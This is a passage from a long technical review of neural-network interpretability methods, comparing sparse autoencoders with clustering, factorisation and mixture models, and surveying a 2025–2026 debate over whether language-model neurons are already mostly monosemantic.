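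Researchers still have to choose the number of atoms. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 atoms. With 512, one atom responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three base64 atoms, which responded mostly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text, respectively. They called this feature splitting and concluded that the exact number of atoms matters less than it seems, because a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of the same features. They were less concerned about the exact number than Nguyen and colleagues were for facets, but their conclusion leaves unclear what counts as one feature.

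### From made-up data to language models

In Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made artificial activations from known features and tested whether an autoencoder could find them. They were surprised that a single hidden layer with a sparsity penalty was enough to find them. According to *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, a replication by other researchers, the method at first struggled on real models and then showed promise on extremely small ones. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Bricken's group was still exploring several approaches.

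Researchers needed a way to measure the readability of atoms from real models without relying on people, and *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) provided one. GPT-4 reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. It then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

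OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer, on a mixture of top and random texts. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for readable directions by repeatedly explaining a direction and then adjusting it to fit the explanation better. These directions averaged 0.718. The high average is partly due to the search optimising the score itself, but it shows that a layer can contain directions far more readable than its neurons.

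A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is mixed. OpenAI notes that some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for, and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. High scores were not reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates in the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about, and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in question.

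Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this kind of score to compare an autoencoder's atoms with the network's own neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the procedure described in their interim post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five pieces of text, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict activations on ten more: five that strongly activated the atom and five chosen at random. The atoms scored highest, and neither kind of component analysis did better than the neurons.

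### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken and colleagues published their study in October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published theirs. They chose a one-layer transformer because its 512 neurons affect the output almost directly, which made it easy to see what each atom does. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

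One of the researchers rated atoms and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings, out of 14, reflected how well an explanation fitted the activations and their effects on the output, and how specific it was. To avoid the problem with top examples, the rater saw texts from across each atom's or neuron's range of activation and scored each part of the range separately. The median was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't suggest an explanation.

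The gap is very large, but it comes from one rater's scores for 162 atoms and neurons. The researchers had also left out 460 atoms that were never or hardly ever active. The typical neuron scored 0 here, even though about a third of ordinary neurons had passed the test in *Softmax Linear Units*. The networks were different, but this is probably also partly because the earlier test used only the strongest activations.

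One atom responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training data but 81 percent of the cases in which the atom is active and 98 percent of those in which it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script. The atom draws noticeably on 27 neurons, and the neuron most similar to it responds to a mixture of languages other than English, so someone studying the network one neuron at a time would almost certainly have missed it.

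An autoencoder could find patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by changing the atoms' weights. When they subtracted the Arabic atom from the activations, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held an atom at a high value while the network generated text, the text matched the atom's explanation. They had trained the autoencoder only on the layer's activations, not on their effects, so these results are independent evidence that the network uses the atoms.

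The researchers were less sure how much of the layer they had explained. Replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79 percent of the layer's benefit to the network's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 atoms preserved 94.5 percent. They regard such figures as overestimates, because a small new layer trained from scratch can do about as well.

### Scaling up, and the reasons for the choice

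In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of two Google models, with tens of millions of atoms in total. The collection let other researchers study atoms without training an autoencoder themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites studies that use autoencoders to search documents, make models refuse requests and remove knowledge from models.

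Sparse autoencoders had practical advantages over earlier methods. They need only activations, while Network Dissection and Net2Vec need human-labelled images. PURE and concept vectors start from a chosen neuron, but an autoencoder covers a whole layer at once and can find a feature that is weak in every neuron. It can also assign several atoms to one input, where k-means assigns the input to a single cluster. Because an atom is a direction, researchers can measure it in new inputs and turn it up or down, which they can't do with a picture of a facet.

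Sparse autoencoders also appealed to researchers because they could be trained with relatively little computation. Cunningham and colleagues used orders of magnitude less than was needed to train the models they studied. Bricken and colleagues were more cautious about large models. They calculated that an autoencoder with 100 atoms per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more computation than training the original model. Still, AI companies were used to solving engineering problems of this kind, whereas there was no obvious way to scale up methods that relied on people to look at plots or judge clusters.

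These are good reasons to prefer a method, but they don't show that it gives more accurate descriptions. In the 2023 comparisons, an autoencoder's atoms were easier to explain than neurons, random directions and the results of component analysis. The comparisons didn't include any method that splits a neuron by its examples, its range of activation or its incoming connections. PURE, the first of the methods described here to sort a neuron's responses by their causes, appeared only in 2024, when sparse autoencoders were already the standard tool.

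## How the older methods compare with sparse autoencoders in tests

Researchers began testing sparse autoencoders against older methods only around the time autoencoders became standard. They measured how well each method rebuilds activations, how easy its parts are to interpret, and how useful those parts are for detecting a concept or steering what a model writes. Clustering, factorisation and mixture models often matched or beat autoencoders. The comparisons left out methods that split a single neuron by the causes of its responses, although Dreyer and colleagues had found that sorting by causes works better than sorting by activations.

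### Rebuilding activations

K-means can also rebuild a layer's activations fairly accurately, so accurate reconstruction may not show that an autoencoder has found the layer's real features. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim tested k-means on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 numbers. K-means describes each vector with a single cluster centre, while an autoencoder may use dozens of atoms. Heimersheim used about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, to match the number of atoms in the autoencoders. K-means explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance in the activations, which was comparable to basic autoencoders but less than better ones, which often exceeded 90 percent.

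Heimersheim's first version made clustering look stronger, but Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen pointed out errors in it, mainly in the definition of explained variance. Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against autoencoders. The result still suggests that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of sparse features, since thousands of cluster centres may cover a space fairly well whatever its structure.

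Classic dictionary learning, such as the k-SVD algorithm that Arora and colleagues used on word vectors, is more competitive with sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites comparisons suggesting that the main advantage of sparse autoencoders is speed, and that classic methods still find better dictionaries in some cases. It also cites a 2026 result by Liu and Han that independent component analysis can perform about as well as sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han suggest that the method did badly in earlier tests because its usual implementations don't suit the size and statistics of network activations.

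Autoencoders have improved too. The original design penalises total weight, which makes every weight too small. For example, if an activation is exactly twice one atom and λ = 0.4, training minimises (2 − f)² + 0.4f, so the best weight f is 1.8 instead of 2. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest weights, usually between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each atom and set any weight below it to zero. These designs give better reconstructions at the same sparsity, but according to the review, this doesn't reliably improve results in practical tests. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama models, uses top-k, so researchers who compared older methods with these collections were testing modern autoencoders.

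### Readable directions in image networks

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from k-means, principal component analysis, independent component analysis, non-negative factorisation and a sparse autoencoder of the kind Sharkey's group introduced in 2022. For each direction, they took the five highest-scoring images and used a separate vision network to measure how alike they looked.

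K-means did best, averaging −0.0159 compared with −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, in arbitrary units where values nearer zero are better. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no difference. K-means directions were also more readable than single neurons in recordings from monkey visual cortex.

This measure probably favours clustering. K-means groups images with similar activations, and such images tend to look alike, so the method itself should make the top five images for a cluster's centre similar. The similarity measure also agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters still did better than neurons on images from the middle of their ranges, but they also found a gap between neurons and clusters in untrained networks.

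Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, used human participants instead. They chose 80 neurons from across a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used non-negative factorisation to describe the layer's activations with ten directions, and picked the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones.

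The 560 participants, who gave 15,720 responses, found the directions easier to interpret than the neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Removing a direction also reduced the network's output for an image more than removing a neuron did. Colin and colleagues present these results as evidence for dictionary learning over single neurons, and they are much stronger evidence than the single rater's scores in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

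However, they used non-negative factorisation rather than an autoencoder, and applied it to one neuron's strongest images at a time, much as O'Mahony and colleagues split a neuron by its examples. They also tested only one of each neuron's ten directions, so the result shows that the main part of a neuron's response is clearer than the whole, but not that all ten parts are clear.

### Concepts that share a unit

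Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared an autoencoder's atoms with a language model's own units on labelled text. They point out that a unit can respond to several concepts and still distinguish them, if each concept produces a different range of activation. To measure this, they compare the distributions of a unit's activation for k concepts:

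D = √(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / √(log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of all the distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of spread in bits. Suppose a unit outputs 1 or 2 equally often for cats, and 2 or 3 equally often for cars. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average gives 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so D is √0.5, or about 0.71. A unit that always outputs 1 for cats and 3 for cars scores 1, the maximum. A unit with a separate range of outputs for each concept therefore scores as high as a unit with a single meaning.

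On five sets of text, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had average scores between 0.31 and 0.41. A Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 atoms scored between 0.43 and 0.65, and one with about 65,000 scored between 0.45 and 0.71. Some atoms were still mixed. The researchers compared the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and found that all four shared about 38 percent of them in the base model and about 18 percent in the smaller autoencoder.

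The base model was probably a weak comparison. Its "neurons" here are the individual numbers in the vector passed between layers. Like the numbers in BERT's output vector, they are not especially likely to correspond to meanings. The score is also a perfect 1 for any unit that is active for only one of the concepts. An atom that is active only a few times could easily meet this condition by chance, and autoencoders have many such atoms.

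Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to remove one concept from the model while leaving the others intact. One of their methods divides a unit's range, much as Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues did with bands. If an activation of 2 is three times as common in texts about sport as in texts about business, the method treats it as 75 percent sport and, to remove sport, reduces it to 0.5. The method worked better on the autoencoder than on the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching off whole units worked better on the autoencoder in only 19 of 40, so the autoencoder's advantage depended on treating different activations of the same unit differently.

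### Detecting concepts with clusters

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". Each has 144 texts for choosing or training a detector and 72 for testing it. As in the PRISM tests, the score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

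Rumbelow (2026) tested a simple clustering method in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method processes activation vectors from ordinary text one at a time. If a vector is close enough to the nearest "exemplar", an earlier vector that started a cluster, it joins that cluster. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new cluster. Researchers set the distance threshold, which determines how many clusters form. (Neelakantan and colleagues had used a similar threshold to add senses of a word.) For each concept, Rumbelow used the labelled texts to choose the cluster that detected it best. The table compares the results with published scores for other methods on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

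| Detector | What the labels were for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a trained intervention | Training | 0.965 |
| Linear probe, or difference between averages | Training | 0.946 |
| Rumbelow's clusters, best version | Choosing a cluster | 0.937 |
| Word counts | Training | 0.931 |
| Prompt containing the concept | None | 0.921 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best atom | Choosing an atom | 0.911 |
| Sparse autoencoder, atom paired in advance | None | 0.755 |
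| Principal component analysis | Training | 0.712 |

The 500 concepts are automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's atoms, and the autoencoder's lower score comes from using each atom to detect its own description. Using labels to choose the atom for each concept raised the score to 0.911. Many descriptions apparently fit their atoms poorly, even though the dictionary contained an atom that could detect the concept. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.937 and 0.911, a small difference.

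The clusters' lead also depended on comparing texts with the average of each cluster. When Rumbelow used the exemplars instead, only one of five versions beat 0.911. With averages, a version with only 226 clusters still scored 0.889, although the autoencoder has more than 16,000 atoms. Building the clusters took about a thousandth as much text as training the autoencoder.

On AxBench, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, higher than any single atom and nearly as high as the clusters. Many of the concepts must therefore be easy to detect from vocabulary alone, so AxBench is a limited test of how well a method describes a network.

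Clustering and sparse autoencoders may also find similar features in simpler data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of social media posts, applied both methods to text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and found similar sets of features. It got similar results from principal component analysis by counting the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features.

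*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls clustering a "primitive" form of explanation because it doesn't describe causes. The criticism is fair for clusters that only sort examples, but it also applies to an autoencoder trained only to rebuild activations. With either method, researchers can intervene in the network to test the effects of the clusters or features they find.

### Groups of neurons that add up

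Non-negative factorisation needs data without negative numbers, which rules it out for most language models. Semi-non-negative factorisation allows negative numbers in the data and the atoms but not in the weights. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) chose it for this reason, and Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used it on the neurons of language models. They write a table of neuron activations A as

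A ≈ ZY

where each column of Z is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y gives the non-negative weight of each group for each token (a word or part of a word). After each update they keep only the largest entries in every column of Z, so that each group is small. A large entry in Y also shows directly which text produced a group.

They extracted 100 to 400 groups from layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each group and wrote new sentences that did or didn't fit the description. In most layers, more than three quarters of the groups matched the sentences that fit better than those that didn't. The groups did about as well as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and better than autoencoders with the same number of atoms trained on the same data.

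The groups did better at steering. Shafran and colleagues strengthened one group, or one autoencoder atom, while the model continued the words "I think that". They scored the continuation on how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The groups beat the autoencoders in every tested layer of the two larger models, and often matched a method that builds directions from labelled examples.

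But the comparison may favour the groups. A factorisation with 100 groups will tend to find broad, common patterns, while 100 atoms drawn at random from a dictionary of tens of thousands will include many narrow ones, which may be harder to steer with. The same-size autoencoders had far fewer atoms and less data than researchers normally give them. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested more than 500 groups.

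They also found one way that a single neuron takes part in several meanings. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Strengthening the core raised the model's scores for all seven words by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores for the other days by −1.7 to +0.6. A core neuron would look mixed to someone expecting one day per neuron, but it has a clear function as part of the group.

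### Regions instead of directions

A direction measures how much of something is present, so it is poorly suited to picking out a concept in the middle of a range. Suppose three concepts give the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Along any direction, the second concept's score is halfway between the other two, so no single cut-off separates it from both. A cluster centred on (1, 1) easily separates it from both. Berkeley's hidden unit 8 had the same arrangement in one dimension, with the band for IF...THEN between the bands for two other connectives.

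Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combined regions with directions in a mixture of factor analysers. It is a mixture of bell curves, like Athiwaratkun and Wilson's model of word meanings, but each curve varies mainly along a few directions of its own:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here πₖ is the share of region k, μₖ is its centre, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and Ψ is leftover noise. The model describes an activation as a centre plus an offset, x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz. For a region with its centre at (10, 4) and a single direction (1, 1), the point (12, 6) is the centre plus twice that direction.

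The researchers fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B, with ten directions per region. They used k-means to find the starting centres. One region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association", while moving it along one of the region's directions promotes words related to sports leagues, historic registers or political committees. These directions have a meaning only inside the region, whereas an autoencoder's atoms are supposed to mean the same thing everywhere.

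Shafran and colleagues tested whether each method could find the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, such as which continent a place is on. They changed that part and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. The multiple-choice task tests whether a method can find where the model records the correct answer's position. The figures are percentages. The DAS method learns the right directions from labels.

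| Model and task | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture model | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
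| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture model beat the autoencoder in all eight rows, and even principal component analysis beat it in four. The mixture model had one advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the benchmark's own training data for this test. When they used only its centres in Gemma, scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but multiple choice fell from 80 to 39 percent. The centres were enough to recover general facts about a place, but the position of an answer depended on variation around them, which plain clustering discards.

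The methods differed most in how interpretable their parts were. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations into parts with each method and measured the share of the total length that came from parts that made sense in context. It was 0.96 for the mixture model and 0.29 for the autoencoders. But the mixture model gives only two parts, a centre and an offset, while an autoencoder gives many. The judges also assessed an offset by whether similar activations had something in common, and an autoencoder atom by whether its published description suited the text. Poor descriptions would lower the autoencoder's score, as they seem to have done on AxBench.

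In steering, the centres' median score was roughly double the autoencoders' in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Telling the model in its prompt which concept to discuss worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1.

Regions, like clusters, still describe combinations of features poorly. Rumbelow notes that an activation close to both A and B isn't necessarily a sum of A and B, so a picture of a cat on a car remains hard to describe. A mixture model's offsets can record variation within a region, but a feature that appears in many regions may need a separate direction in each.

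### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues saw one atom for base64 split into three when they used a larger dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes helpful and unhelpful cases of this feature splitting. A larger dictionary might helpfully replace a vague atom for "bank" with one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is what researchers had wanted from word senses. It could also produce less helpful atoms that respond to the token "bank" in any context.

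The number of atoms therefore plays the same role as the number of clusters, which Nguyen and colleagues set to ten, Bartunov and colleagues' α, or the number of regions in a mixture model. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's regions mostly narrowed to particular words, while Llama's mostly stayed broad even with 32,000. Among 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions, 61 percent had at least one close neighbour on the same theme, so a single concept is often spread across several regions.

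Shafran, Geiger and Geva argue that feature splitting needn't be an artefact. They repeatedly factorised their neuron groups into fewer groups, and features for single days merged first into a feature for the weekend and then into one for the days of the week. If a network builds narrow features by adding neurons to a shared core, a small and a large dictionary may both be correct at different levels of detail, though a researcher still has to choose the level.

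Absorption is a more serious fault, in which a general atom fails to activate because a more specific one already includes its feature. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short", so "short" gives (1, 1). With one atom for each feature, the weights for "short" add up to 2. If the second atom points along (1, 1) instead, it can rebuild the vector alone with a weight of 1.41. This solution has a lower sparsity penalty, but the "starts with S" atom no longer activates on "short". Researchers can find such gaps by training a linear probe for the same concept and looking for inputs that activate the probe but not the atom.

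In Berkeley's hidden unit 3, one band similarly missed 12 patterns that fitted its description. Clustering makes such gaps unavoidable because each example goes into only one cluster. Absorption reduces autoencoders' advantage here.

Autoencoders with the same design and data can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the atoms stay the same across runs. Common and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. One reason is that when atoms overlap, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation, as "cat plus car" and "dog plus twice cat" did in the toy layer. The review adds that if two autoencoder designs differ less than two runs of the same design do, researchers can't confidently attribute the difference to the design.

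Arora and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in word vectors by merging several runs. This also helps with autoencoders, but training several large ones takes a lot of compute.

Rumbelow's clusters depend on the order of the data. If activations lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.7 on a line and the maximum distance is 1, starting from 0 gives two clusters, because 1.7 is too far away, but starting from 0.8 gives only one. Rumbelow found that large clusters whose members point in similar directions are the most likely to reappear when the order changes. Clusters in the top fifth on a score combining size and similarity had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with about 0.6 for the bottom fifth. The score needs only one run, so researchers can use it to set aside doubtful clusters before interpreting them.

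## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether neurons need splitting

Autoencoders, clusters and mixture models all describe a layer by something other than its neurons. From late 2025 several groups asked whether the neurons in the MLP blocks of transformer language models would do just as well. A transformer passes a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one activation from the residual stream. It then multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

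### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers at the research lab Transluce reported in November 2025 that a few neurons can account for a language model's behaviour on a simple task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. (This is a different Arora from the one who worked on word vectors.) The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They scored the model on each sentence by how much it preferred the right verb. To find a circuit, they estimated how much each neuron affects this score, kept the k neurons with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activation.

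Faithfulness and completeness measure how good a circuit is. Suppose the intact model scores 5, and the model with every neuron set to its average scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, where 1 is perfect. If the model without the circuit scores 1.2, the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05, where 0 is perfect because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

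Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had usually measured the block's output, the sum of what all its neurons add to the residual stream. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 3 and the output vector (1, −1, 1, 1). The block's output is then (3, −3, 3, 3). One neuron produced this output, but someone who treats the four numbers as units will find that all four matter. When Arora, Wu and colleagues measured activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function singles out the neurons' axes, while nothing singles out the axes of the output. Work published after Bau and colleagues' rotation test had explained that test's result the same way.

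Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder atoms because of the method used to estimate effects. Integrated gradients, which CODEC also uses, needed ten backward passes per example and is noisy in deep networks. A newer method, RelP, needs one. It treats the non-linear steps as fixed weights for a given input. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the multiplier is 0.88, and RelP holds it at 0.88 while tracing effects backwards. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with autoencoders closed.

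In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Arora, Wu and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

These results remove one reason for preferring autoencoders, the claim that only their atoms give small circuits. They don't show that each neuron responds to only one feature. One of the 200 neurons might also respond to Korean text, and tests on English verbs would not reveal it.

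### The car circuit again

Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are mostly clean in a long essay of October 2026 that spread well beyond the field. The essay begins with the circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car feature seems to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had found this circuit in 2019 and interpreted it as superposition. If they were right, some later neuron should add up those dog neurons to recover the car. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does this. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

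According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata has also reinterpreted the cat-and-car unit and now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020 he and his co-authors looked for a shared element in pictures made for this unit and found none, so the pictures evidently allow more than one interpretation. The V-shape explanation would also have to account for the cat legs that excite the unit.

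The retrained networks are better evidence than any rereading of one unit.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools for examining the neurons and faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements that others had designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret, though what counts as easy is a judgement. If the neurons had been mixed because the layer had too few of them, retraining at the same size shouldn't have made them interpretable.

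Cammarata also trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for specific cars. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, by contrast, features without their own dimension shared one with other features, even unrelated ones.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea goes back to *Multimodal Neurons*, and the CLIP neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip could be an example. Recursive generalization explains why the things in a mixture are seldom arbitrary. But several small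 steps can still lead to two meanings with nothing in common, and someone who sees only those two meanings will call the neuron mixed.

### Splitting at zero

In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that it computes from the residual stream:

a = SiLU(g) × u

The first number, g, works as a gate. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so u = 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and u = −2 gives −5.7. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is −0.14, so u = 2 gives an activation of only −0.28. The neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign. It multiplies its output vector by the activation, so the two signs (the neuron's two poles) push the model in opposite directions.

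In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, and OpenAI's project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

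Part of the contrast comes from counting a neuron's positive and negative activations, its two poles, separately. A neuron that detects cats when positive and tax law when negative is mixed as a whole, but each of its poles is clean. The claim that neurons don't need splitting therefore already includes one split, at zero. This split is the simplest case of the banding that Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues did in 1995.

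### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9 percent.

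La Rosa and colleagues had judged about 85 percent of units to be mixed when they counted every range of activation, including weak ones. If the model hardly needs the weak activations, their confusing meanings matter less. But an average loss can hide damage to rare abilities, because they contribute little to the average.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which upstream neurons drove a neuron's firings and which downstream neurons used the result. They clustered these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. The others had a few modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are mixed. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

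Sanger sorted a unit's downstream effects in 1989, and PURE sorted a neuron's responses by their upstream causes in 2024. Modes combine the two approaches. This could help with cases like the two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1, because it adds evidence about whether both pathways affect later neurons in the same way. The method still relies on clustering, so researchers must decide how different two circuits have to be to count as two modes.

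The group also tested written descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote its description, which a second model used in three ways.

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be recovered.
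- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. A description that only mentions Colorado is enough to distinguish passages about Denver from random text, even if the neuron responds to every western state. The simulation test is harder to pass by luck, because a vague description gives wrong values on particular tokens, and those errors affect the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline. Neuron studies need this control because people had found patterns for random directions in BERT as often as for neurons.

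### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, regardless of what made it fire. Their main example is the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Sorting the neuron's inputs would have produced a hacking cluster and a Bible cluster.

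In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This doesn't conflict with the many studies that found mixed inputs, because it measures outputs. A neuron has only one output vector, so each pole always pushes in one direction, however varied its inputs are. That is why Sanger's slice for a single unit had only one component when computed without the correct answers. A pole's single direction could have stood for two unrelated things, but it rarely did in Shone and Dunlap's sample. Later layers might still use the same push differently in different contexts. They partly checked for this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

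Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training.

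### What counts as one job

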